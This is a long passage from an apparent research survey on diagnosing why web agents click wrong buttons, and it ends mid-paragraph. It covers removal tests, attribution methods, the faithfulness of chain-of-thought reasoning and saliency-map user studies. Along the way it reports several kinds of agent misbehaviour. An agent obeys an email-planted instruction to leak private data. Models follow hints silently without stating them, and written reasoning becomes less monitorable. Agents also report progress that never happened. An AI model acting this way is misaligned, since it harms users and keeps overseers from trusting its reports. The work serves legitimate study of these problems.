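If a shopper buys x without noticing that y is also for sale, the purchase doesn't show that they prefer x to y. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) make this point in *Revealed Attention* about economists' usual practice of inferring preferences from choices. In their model, the shopper picks the best option from a consideration set, and an observer who sees only the choices has to work out what was in it.

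Let S be all the options on offer and Γ(S) the ones the shopper considers. The model makes one assumption about Γ, and a Γ that meets it is called an attention filter:

if y is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S without y) = Γ(S)

The condition is that removing an option the shopper ignored does not change which options the shopper considers. Many common shortcuts satisfy it, such as considering only the three cheapest suppliers or only the first page of search results.

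Suppose the shopper picks x from S but picks something else when y is no longer available. If the shopper had ignored y, the consideration set would have stayed the same and x would still have been the best option in it. Since the choice changed, the shopper must have considered y. The shopper must also prefer x to y, because they considered both and picked x.

Removing a rejected option can change a choice if another option takes its place. For example, if a buyer considers only the three cheapest suppliers and one of the two they rejected closes, they will then consider the fourth cheapest and may like it best.

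If the choice stays the same after y is removed, the shopper may have ignored y, or may have considered it and preferred x. A shopper who compares every option and has stable preferences will never change a choice because a rejected option disappears, so the test reveals nothing about the most careful shoppers. Lecture slides from Columbia University make the related criticism that without such changes in choice, the model gives no information about preferences.

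Proving that a shopper overlooked something takes more evidence. If other choices show that the shopper prefers y to x, but the shopper takes x when both are available, then y cannot have been in the consideration set. This inference is risky for a web agent, because an agent that confuses two labels can consider both buttons and still press the less preferred one.

The attention-filter condition may not hold for a language model either. Deleting a row moves everything below it and changes the model's calculations for the rest of the page, which could change the click even if the row played no part in the choice. Masatlioglu and colleagues argue that a rational chooser satisfies the condition, except when the set of options itself carries information. A passenger panel with no row for adults is such a case, because it suggests that the page is broken or incomplete.

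### Making the button more prominent

A complementary test is to keep the "+" button beside Adults but make it larger or give it a bright background. If the agent had overlooked the button, it should now press the button more often.

An increase would fit that explanation but not prove it, because the agent may have considered the button all along and treated the bright colour as a recommendation. If nothing changes, the agent may have rejected the button, confused the labels or relied on the accessibility tree, which usually leaves out size and colour.

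The test is still useful in practice. If enlarging a button prevents the mistake, a website owner can make that change without knowing why it works.

### Testing an agent whose choices vary

The model in *Revealed Attention* assumes that the same options always lead to the same choice. A web agent may press different buttons on identical pages, because software usually picks each token partly at random. One changed click after a removal could therefore be chance, and the tester has to compare rates:

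1. Load the exact input that the model received at the step, including the screenshot, the page text and the history.
2. Run the step many times and record which button the agent chooses, without carrying out the click.
3. Delete the element from every form of the page that the model receives, and repeat.
4. Delete an unrelated element of similar size and repeat, to measure the effect of disturbing the page at all.
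5. Compare the click rates.

The counts below are invented to show how this would work on Booking.com, with 50 runs of each version.

| Version of the page | "+" beside Children | "+" beside Adults | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| Cabin class row removed | 38 | 7 | 5 |
| Adults row removed | 22 | – | 28 |
| Adults row enlarged | 25 | 21 | 4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions with a row removed. The agent pressed the "+" beside Children in 76% of runs without the cabin class row and 44% without the Adults row, a difference of 32 points. The uncertainty depends on the two rates, p₁ and p₂, and the numbers of runs, n₁ and n₂:

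standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

This gives about 9 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 14 to 50 points. The Adults row very probably affected the click.

If each run behaves like a shopper in the model, the drop also sets a minimum for how often the agent considered the Adults row. An agent that ignored the row would have pressed the same "+" without it, so the agent must have considered the row in at least roughly a third of runs, with the same uncertainty. The few runs in which it pressed the "+" beside Adults cannot explain the drop, because removing the row could only have added clicks on Children from those runs.

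Here, "considered" means little more than "made a difference". The agent may have read the word "Adults" and matched it with the wrong "+" button. To check this, the tester could delete only the word in one version and only the button in another. If deleting the word reduced the clicks on Children and deleting the button did not, the most likely cause would be that the agent had matched the label with the wrong button.

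In this invented case, enlarging the row raised clicks on the correct button from 12% to 42%, an increase of 30 percentage points with an interval of about 14 to 46. A more prominent row would help but not fix the problem.

Small tests give very imprecise estimates of influence. With ten runs of each version, if the number of runs in which the agent clicked fell from eight to four, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would be about 0 to 80 percentage points. Having a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 runs of each version. Even a large test would show what the agent tends to do on this page, not what happened in the run that went wrong.

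The four versions in the table need 200 model calls for a single step. Testing all 50 elements that SeeAct's ranker keeps, with 50 runs each, would need 2,500 calls. Removal tests are therefore better suited to answering a user's question about one button, as the Whyline does, than to marking every considered element at every step.

They cost less when the model's provider reveals probabilities. The tester can then compare the probability of the same click on two versions of the page:

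effect = log p(click | original page) − log p(click | page without the element)

If removing an element lowered the probability of the agent's action from 0.80 to 0.44, the effect would be about 0.60, measured as the drop in natural log probability. This measure can be misleading when the agent writes a rationale first. Once the rationale includes "I will press the second plus button", the click is almost certain whatever the page shows, so the tester has to let the agent write a new rationale for each version of the page. The measure can also mislead when the agent writes coordinates, because it can press the same button at many points, and the probability of one point leaves out the others.

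### Blacking out the correct button

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-ScanKit*, ran removal tests on small open agents that operate phones. They used steps that the agents had got right, with an instruction that described the next action. In one test they covered the target with a black block of 50 pixels, and in another they painted over it in the colours of the surrounding pixels. They measured how often the new click landed within 50 pixels of the old one.

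In a third test, they cropped the screen to the quarter that contained the target and enlarged it, so the target stayed visible but moved. For five of the eleven agents, the table gives the percentage of clicks that stayed near the target's old position.

| Agent | Target blacked out | Target painted over | Target moved by enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguvis-7B | 99.5 | 97.2 | 0.7 |
| OS-Genesis-8B | 98.8 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
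| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 0.8 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 49.0 | 54.8 | 0.4 |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 45.3 | 39.1 | 0.7 |

Agents often clicked where the button had been, and rarely went back, waited or stopped instead. The most cautious agent, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, took one of these three actions in 18.2% of cases when the button was blacked out.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the agents rely heavily on remembered positions. The evidence is strong for OS-Genesis-8B, which kept clicking the old position after the target had moved. Aguvis-7B almost never did this, so it must have been using what was on the screen. When the target was blacked out, it may have inferred the right place from nearby labels or from the black block itself.

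If an agent still clicks the same spot after someone deletes a button, these results suggest that it may have used the button in the original run and fallen back on the button's surroundings in the test. The agents tested were small and their instructions told them what to press, so current web agents may behave differently.

### Changing how a listing looks

In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how prominence affects agents' choices on saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking.com, Expedia and NPR. On each page, they made 48 versions of the first item, such as a hotel or a news article, changing its appearance or position but not its content. Four agents scrolled through the pages and clicked an item, with 50 runs for each version.

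Bright backgrounds raised the item's click rate by an average of 11.7 points. Enlarging the item to 1.2 or 1.5 times its size also raised clicks, while moving it down the page usually reduced them. On the Booking.com page, UI-TARS 7B clicked the hotel in 18% of runs when it was first in the list and never when it was in the middle. Fonts and text colours had little consistent effect. With 48 versions and a 5% threshold for significance, two or three results for each agent and website could appear significant by chance, so the broad patterns are more reliable than the result for any single colour or font.

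Yu and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each agent's written reasoning mentioned the item. They report that versions with more clicks generally had more mentions, which would suggest that prominence increases clicks by getting the item noticed. But some of their averages across the websites do not fit this pattern.

| Agent and change | Clicks, original → changed | Mentions, original → changed |
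|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B, moved to sidebar | 26% → 6% | 56% → 16% |
| OpenAI's agent, orange background | 36% → 50% | 65% → 67% |
| GLM-4.1v-9B, green background | 28% → 77% | 41% → 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, slightly blurred picture | 32% → 7% | 55% → 60% |

The agent seems to have overlooked the item in the sidebar, because clicks and mentions fell together. With the green background, clicks on the item nearly tripled while mentions stayed the same. In at least 37% of those runs, the agent must have clicked the item without a mention that the judge could find. With the picture blurred, Qwen3-VL-8B still mentioned the item but now rarely chose it.

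So appearance can change a choice whether or not the agent mentions the item more often. Any hotel was an acceptable choice, however, so the experiment didn't test errors such as missing a passenger button. Prominence might have less effect when the task clearly favours one button.

### Tracing a click to an earlier step

An agent may click the wrong button because of something earlier in the run. For example, if it had written "the second plus button adds adults" two steps before, changing the current page might not change the click. Several methods therefore test or score the history instead of the page.

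Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the history to the model one piece at a time and track the probability of the action it eventually took. A piece is one message, thought, tool call or result. The gain from piece i is:

gain = log p(action | pieces 1 to i) − log p(action | pieces 1 to i − 1)

Suppose the probability of pressing the "+" beside Children is 0.05 before the agent's note about the second button and 0.60 after it. The note's gain is then about 2.5. This method credits the piece that first introduces the information, so a later repeat gets little credit even if the agent relied on it.

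The method then scores each sentence in the pieces with the highest gains by adding two numbers. The first is how far the action's log-probability falls when the sentence is removed. The second compares the log-probability given that sentence alone with the log-probability given the full history up to that point. The score therefore favours sentences whose removal makes the action much less likely and that, on their own, make it almost as likely as the full history does.

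In one test case, an assistant opened an email containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger, and obeyed it. The method scored that instruction highest. Across eight constructed runs, the method's top sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked in 15 of 16 cases (94%), compared with 13 of 16 (81%) for leaving out one sentence at a time, a difference of only two cases. The annotators were also judging which sentences had probably mattered, so agreement with them shows that an explanation is plausible but doesn't establish that it is faithful.

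An action can have several causes, and a single ranking mixes them together. The agent may have opened the passenger panel because of the user's request but picked the button because of its own note. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, therefore have the user ask a specific question, such as where a reservation number came from. The method works as follows:

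1. Software writes an alternative action that leaves out the part in question, such as continuing without that reservation number.
2. A small open model reads the history and compares the real action with the alternative. The software does this twice with the labels swapped, because models can favour an option labelled A.
3. A gradient measures how sensitive the comparison is to each token in the history.
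4. The software gives more weight to tokens related to the question and combines the scores for each step.

Three small models rank the steps in this way. If they agree on the top step, the software reports it. Otherwise, a language model chooses among their top candidates. On 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1, this method found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole run. Each small model needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas leaving out each step in turn took about 41 forward passes on average.

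The method works without access to the model that acted, so it is practical for closed agents. But the gradients show what matters to the small models, not to GPT-4.1. Liu and Venkateswaran's team say the result traces where information appears in the visible history and does not establish what happened inside the agent. That may be enough for a user who wants to know where a wrong date came from.

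### Rerunning from an earlier step

A developer can test whether an earlier step caused the outcome by changing that step and letting the agent continue. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) argues against deleting the step, because this puts the agent in a situation it would not normally meet. Instead, the developer can have the agent make that decision again and see whether the outcome changes.

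Testing one step's influence is difficult because every later step may change too. Mahale demonstrates this with an artificial run of four steps. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1, and a later tool call copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of these two values, and the other two steps have no influence. The table shows the estimated effect of each step in a run where the outcome was 1.

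| Step | New randomness afterwards | Same randomness afterwards | Later steps held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step with no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Step with no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the later steps use new random numbers, the first step appears as important as the retrieval, because rerunning from the first step also redoes the retrieval. Reusing the original random numbers removes this false effect. Holding the later steps fixed measures only the retrieval's direct effect, not its influence through the tool call.

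Even with the same random numbers, an effect of zero does not prove that a step had no influence. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value. The outcome is then the average of a 0 and a 1 whatever the retrieval returns, so the estimated effect is exactly zero. Similarly, in *Revealed Attention*, an unchanged choice does not prove that the removed option was ignored. A zero is also uninformative if the agent makes the same decision every time it repeats the step, because the test has then changed nothing.

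The methods can give different answers about which step to blame. Mahale compared two rules for choosing it. One picks the step with the largest effect under the same random numbers, and the other, an earlier rule by Shah, picks the last step that still affects the outcome. The two rules chose different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Mahale considers both answers reasonable, because the first rule finds the decision that made the difference and the second finds the point where the outcome became fixed. On Booking.com, the first might pick the agent's mistaken note and the second the click itself.

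Real agents are harder to rerun than this entirely artificial example. Once one step changes, the agent may reach a different page, and reusing the original random numbers may produce different words. Suppose the change moves 18% of the probability from some tokens to others. The best possible method for matching the two runs would pick the same token in both 82% of the time. If the shift stayed that large for ten tokens in a row, the runs would agree on all ten only about 14% of the time.

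Reruns can differ even when nobody changes anything. Mahale cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests with random sampling switched off, because the server grouped requests differently as its load varied. A developer therefore needs to measure how much unchanged runs differ before attributing a difference to a step. Pages on live websites, such as those on which Aghzal and colleagues studied invented page elements, can also change between runs. Some steps, such as paying for a flight, can't be repeated safely.

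### Checking each step against rules

Developers can also look for the faulty step without rerunning anything. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rules for a failed run and checks every step against them. Some rules come from the descriptions of the agent's tools and any written policy, and others from what has already happened in the run. In one example, an agent said that a shop had 11 T-shirt options, and the system used a rule to recount them from the shop's data.

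Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test to pass. Code performs simple tests, and a language model judges the rest. The system records every violation with its evidence, and another language model uses this list to pick the first error the agent did not recover from. The approach resembles ReUseIt's condition checks, but works after the failure instead of during the run.

To test it, Barke and colleagues had people mark that error in 170 failed runs, which took an average of 20 to 24 minutes per run. The table shows how often GPT-5 picked exactly the same step, with and without the system's help.

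| Type of run | GPT-5 alone | With AGENTRX |
|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Tasks from earlier datasets | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The second column uses the best of several configurations for each type, which somewhat overstates the system's performance. The gain was small on web and file tasks, the type closest to a web agent's work. Those runs were long, with a median of 33 steps, and the system still missed the exact step in almost two-thirds of them. The cheaper version of the system cost about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for GPT-5 alone.

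A system can detect a real violation and still misidentify the cause of a failure. In one web task, the agent had not downloaded a PDF but planned its next steps as if it had. The system attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, a diagnosis that would lead a user to try to fix the filter.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of diagnosis with feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. The researchers first applied attribution to classifiers that sorted job adverts into IT and non-IT jobs. For the simpler classifier, the ranking of influential words stayed similar when they altered the text slightly (correlation 0.86).

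In the agent experiment, GPT-5 read the records of 50 airline customer-service runs and marked six kinds of problem. The clearest sign of failure was the agent losing track of the current state, such as which booking it was changing. GPT-5 marked this in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These percentages correspond to 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper's summary of results lists 22 and 28. On a set of web tasks, only two of 33 runs succeeded, too few to show which problems led to failure.

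The researchers then combined the approaches. They trained a simple model to predict success in the airline runs from GPT-5's six marks, and used SHAP, a common attribution method, to score each mark's influence. Misreading the user's goal ranked highest, followed by losing track of the state. These scores describe the runs as a group and do not show where a particular run went wrong.

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that diagnosing an agent requires the record of its run and that attribution is mainly useful for summaries. Their experiment only partly supports this. They applied SHAP to a model that predicted success, not to the agent's choice of action, so they did not test whether removing a page element or an earlier message could explain a wrong click. They also did not check GPT-5's marks against faults that people had located in the same runs, as Barke and colleagues did.

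## Whether the agent's written reasons report what it weighed

Removal tests and reruns need many extra model calls. Showing a rationale takes almost no extra computation, because most agents already write one. On Booking.com, an agent might write "I need two adults, so I will press the plus button in the passenger panel" just before it clicks. A user can read that in seconds, but it may leave out what led to the click or describe a different click from the one the agent made.

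### What users can see

Interfaces for web agents can already show a rationale for each command, as in the Fara-1.5 runs, and a live view of the browser, as in Magentic-UI. Newer models complicate this because they often write a long reasoning trace and then a short message for the user. The company that runs the model decides how much of the trace others can read.

*Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the controls that AI companies offer on running models. It lists what developers who build on the models can get, according to the companies' documentation as checked in May 2026.

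| Company | Access to the reasoning trace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing; the default for Fable and Mythos models is nothing |
| Google | Visible beside the response in Agent Studio, a console for developers |
| OpenAI | A summary and a count of the reasoning tokens, without the full text |

A company that builds a web agent on one of these OpenAI models can therefore show its users at most a summary of the trace. The summary might keep "adjusting the passenger count" but drop the sentence in which the model compared the two "+" buttons, so users could miss the comparison even if the full trace reported it accurately.

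### The planted-hint test

To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers usually plant an influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses this version:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Add a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and ask again.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
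4. Have a second model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

score = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

If a hint changed 50 answers and the reasoning acknowledged it in 30 of them, the score would be 60%. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

Models often fail this kind of test. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and by researchers at Anthropic in 2025, in which models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it. A good score would also prove little about other influences, since a model may report hints from the user but omit the influence of a page's layout.

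Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Arcuschin and colleagues found models that would answer "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". At least one of the two written justifications must be wrong, and something other than the stated reasons may have produced both answers. Web agents also seem to leave influences out of their written reasons, such as the green background that drew extra clicks in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

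### Influences that arrive through a tool

In most of these tests, the hint is in the user's message, but a web agent gets most of its information from pages and files that its tools return. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hint's location makes a difference.

The researchers gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with a clue about the user's views. The clue appeared in identical wording either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It either stated the user's views or left the model to infer them from material such as emails or browsing history.

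The researchers then checked whether the answer followed the user's preference and whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. This is stricter than the usual test, because a model can mention the preference without saying that it will act on it. The share of answers that silently follow the preference is:

silent following = share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

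For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers follow the preference without stating that decision in the reasoning.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the clue came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between clues in the user's message and clues from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, in some cases partly because they became less open about clues in the user's message.

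The models could generally read the clues: when the researchers asked 11 of them which side a clue favoured, each was right more than 80% of the time. Some answers may still have matched the preference by coincidence, in which case the model made no decision to follow it that the reasoning could report. The questions also concerned opinions and advice rather than clicks. If the pattern holds for clicks, a rationale would be least informative about influences on the page itself, such as a "Recommended" badge beside a hotel.

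### Naming the right button and missing it

A rationale can describe the agent's plan accurately without revealing the error, because the agent usually writes the rationale before the click position. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how agents fail on graphical interfaces, uses the narrow definition of a grounding error and relies on the written reasoning to identify the target the agent meant. By this definition, the rationale for a grounding error looks right, so a user who read "I will press the plus button beside Adults" would find nothing wrong with it.

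*GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested how well models turn such descriptions into positions. The benchmark has 994 instructions that identify an element by its relation to another, such as the icon to the left of "Save". Each instruction has a twin for the same screenshot with the relation changed, for example from left to right, so that a different element is correct. On a subset that people had checked, the best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, hit the target 32.4% of the time, though newer models probably do better. People picked the right element 96.9% of the time, but they only had to choose between the two candidates, while the models had to give a position on the screen.

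Most of the models' clicks landed on neither candidate. When a click did land on a candidate, it was the correct one 82% to 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, nearest and farthest, and positions in a list. For these relations, the models mainly struggled to find the elements, rather than to understand the words. They did about as well as chance on whether an element was inside a panel or partly hidden.

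Jahin and Parvez also gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, a prompt that named the relation and broke the problem into steps. Accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.51). They report that the model already named the relation correctly in its reasoning but then gave the wrong coordinates. Drawing marks on the two candidates raised its accuracy from 22% to 57%, although the marks also meant the model didn't have to search the rest of the screen. The prompting result comes from one small model, but it shows that a model's written reasoning can be sound even when it clicks in the wrong place.

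A rationale is more useful when the plan itself is wrong. If the agent had written "I will press the second plus button, which adds adults", a user who could see that the second button belonged to Children would spot the mistake.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) measured how often an agent's reasoning implies a different action from the one it takes. Three other models read the reasoning of GUI-Owl-7B, a phone agent, and inferred which action it implied. The researchers compared the majority answer with the agent's actual action on 10,000 steps.

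| | Reasoning and action agree | Reasoning and action differ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 5,531 | 456 |
| Wrong action | 1,976 | 2,037 |

About half of the 4,013 wrong actions followed from the agent's written reasoning, so reading it could have revealed the faulty plan. In the other half, the reasoning pointed to a different action from the one the agent took. Of the 108 mismatches the researchers examined, 61.1% involved the wrong type of action and 37.0% the wrong target. The judges were right on 89.8% of 648 hand-picked test cases, so the true share of mismatches could be noticeably higher or lower.

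Software could also warn users when the agent's reasoning and action differ. In the table, the agent was wrong on 82% of these steps, compared with 26% of the others. Flagging the mismatches wouldn't require an explanation of why they occurred, and the flags would help users decide which steps to check. Detecting them would take several extra model calls per step, and more than a quarter of the actions without a flag would still be wrong.

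### When the task requires written reasoning

Supporters of reading a model's reasoning accept that it is imperfect but argue that it still reveals a great deal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring the chain of thought (the reasoning trace) can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

Their main argument is that when a task is too hard to solve without writing down intermediate steps, a model cannot easily leave those steps out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. An agent comparing the total cost of eight flights with different baggage fees may have to write down the sums, but it can probably press a "+" without writing anything.

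The phone-agent study offers some support for this argument. When the researchers kept the reasoning text the same and had the agent choose an action many times, on most steps it nearly always made the same choice. Its choices varied more when it wrote new reasoning each time. The text therefore seems to affect the action, but this doesn't show that the text mentions everything that influenced the choice.

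However, GUI-Owl-7B did better without written reasoning on five of six test sets. On the study's own dataset, it chose exactly the right action on 67.7% of steps without reasoning and 64.0% with it. Across the models tested, reasoning helped on steps where the agent was otherwise inconsistent and hurt on steps the agent already got right reliably. Many single clicks evidently don't require written reasoning. The argument is stronger for difficult steps, which are also the ones users are most likely to want explained.

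Even on difficult steps, the text may not show how the agent decided. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agent could therefore write a careful comparison of two buttons after it had already chosen one. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) warns against assuming that a monitor will succeed whenever a task requires written reasoning.

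Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control its content when they do write it out. Models that predict text better after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, also reason better without writing. Some changes to a model's architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes.

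Wang and Low's team call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. For web agents, this would mean fewer steps where the agent has to write down how it chose.

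### Checking a rationale against the page

Users can check parts of the agent's rationale against the record of the run. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) requires that, at each step, the agent's response rest on what the interface shows and its action match its stated intention. With saved screenshots that mark where the agent clicked, users can catch many violations of both requirements.

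Screenshots can also expose false claims about progress. *MobiFlow* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, describes agents that fail to open the next page but continue as if they had. The next screenshot would show that the page had not changed.

The table applies these checks to statements the agent might have made on Booking.com.

| Statement in the rationale | What could check it |
|---|---|
| "The panel shows one adult." | The screenshot the model received |
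| "I will press the plus button beside Adults." | The marked position of the click |
| "There are now two adults." | The next screenshot |
| "I compared both plus buttons." | No direct check; a removal test could show whether each button affects the choice |

The first three checks could expose a misread number, a misplaced click or a false report of success. Only the last statement describes the options the agent considered, and no screenshot can confirm it. An interface that shows a rationale could put it beside the saved screenshot and the marked click, and label it "the agent's stated reason" rather than "why the agent did this".

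## What earlier user studies of saliency maps found

The display that Liu and colleagues propose borrows from explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people. Its most common tool for images is the saliency map, a heat map of the regions that supposedly mattered to a model's output. Saliency maps include attention maps. Researchers have tested saliency maps on people for about a decade, using game-playing agents and image classifiers. The maps have helped people find some faults but not others.

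### Game-playing agents

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained two agents to copy an expert agent's moves in the Atari game Breakout. One could cheat because a few pixels at the top of its screen encoded the expert's most likely move. The other saw random pixels there and had to learn from the game itself. The researchers could not tell the two apart by watching them play.

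To make a saliency map, they blurred one small area of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's scores for its possible moves changed:

saliency of an area = ½ × sum of squared changes in the scores

This is a small removal test, so the map has a firmer link to the agent's choice than attention weights do.

Thirty-one students watched videos of both agents, first without the maps and then with them, and said which agent had the more robust strategy. The number who chose the honest agent rose from 11 to 18 of the 31, and the number who chose the cheat fell from 15 to 8. With the maps, 21 students correctly said that the cheat relied mainly on the hint pixels. No group watched the plain videos twice, so a second look may explain some of the improvement.

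Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to see what weak agents ignored. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player must avoid ghosts, one agent's map stayed dark around a nearby ghost, so the researchers checked the rewards and noticed that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it. This closely resembles a web agent missing a button, but the researchers read the map themselves and already knew that ghosts mattered.

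In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour about as well from plain screenshots as from saliency maps of the objects that affected its decisions.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with "reward bars". In their study, 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw what it did. For each possible attack, the reward bars showed the points the agent expected to gain or lose from events such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither.

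At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars made a significant difference across the groups (p = 0.012), while the effect of the maps was weaker and could be chance (p = 0.086). Eight people noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight had seen the reward bars. A map could have shown that friendly forts affected the agent, but not that it predicted the wrong penalty.

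More information also had drawbacks. The group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. On three of the 14 decisions, that group made the least accurate predictions and the group with no explanation made the most accurate.

The reward bars are more like a web agent's candidate scores than an attention map, because they let people compare the chosen action with the alternatives. This is weak but useful evidence for showing scores where they exist.

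### Changing the game to test the map

People can also read too much into a map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

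The researchers then tested some typical claims by changing the game. One claim is that an agent playing Breakout has learned to aim for gaps in the bricks, because the map is often bright around them. The brightness around a gap weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks to one side and strengthened when they shifted them to the other. It depended on where the gap was, so the agent had not simply learned to aim for any gap.

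In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's character. Setting the score to random values made the agent play worse but hardly changed the map, so the map did not show which changes would cause trouble. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot confirm them. A similar test on Booking.com would be to swap the Adults and Children rows and see whether the bright spot follows the label or stays in the same place.

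### Image classifiers

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each prediction, participants could study 12 similar photographs with the network's results, and half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. Those who saw the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045).

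The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Parts of the animal, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of the features named by participants who saw maps, compared with 54.6% for those who didn't. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that this focus on parts may draw attention away from properties that a map cannot locate, such as poor contrast.

Participants did worst on photographs where the network had missed the animal. With and without maps, they predicted only 36.7% of these misses, partly because they expected the network to succeed more often than it did. In the examples, maps of missed animals usually showed very little. A saliency map can highlight evidence for a label but not show which evidence was absent. A web agent's map would have the same limitation if the agent had overlooked the "+" beside Adults.

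A much larger experiment shows how much the benefit depends on the fault. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had 1,150 people learn a classifier's habits from examples and then predict its answers on new images shown without maps. They tested six saliency methods, with about 30 people for each method and task. They also tested an uninformative map that highlighted whatever stood out in the image, regardless of the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last of three sessions.

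| Task | No map | Six saliency methods | Uninformative map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, judged by the background | 62.9 | 67.9–84.1 | 61.4 |
| Leaves that non-experts find hard to classify | 78.6 | 79.5–86.3 | 80.2 |
| Varied photographs, half of them misclassified | 58.8 | 54.1–62.6 | 48.5 |

The maps made it easy to see that the classifier in the husky task relied on snow or grass instead of the animal. They did not consistently help with the misclassified photographs, the task most like working out why an agent made a mistake. Grad-CAM was the best method in the husky task and the worst on these photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which reports the same experiment, concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none. In the last session, only the result for the varied photographs clearly supports this conclusion.

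### Rejecting a faulty classifier

People who notice something odd on a saliency map do not always reject the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the classifiers' predictions of the breed, and saliency maps. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale.

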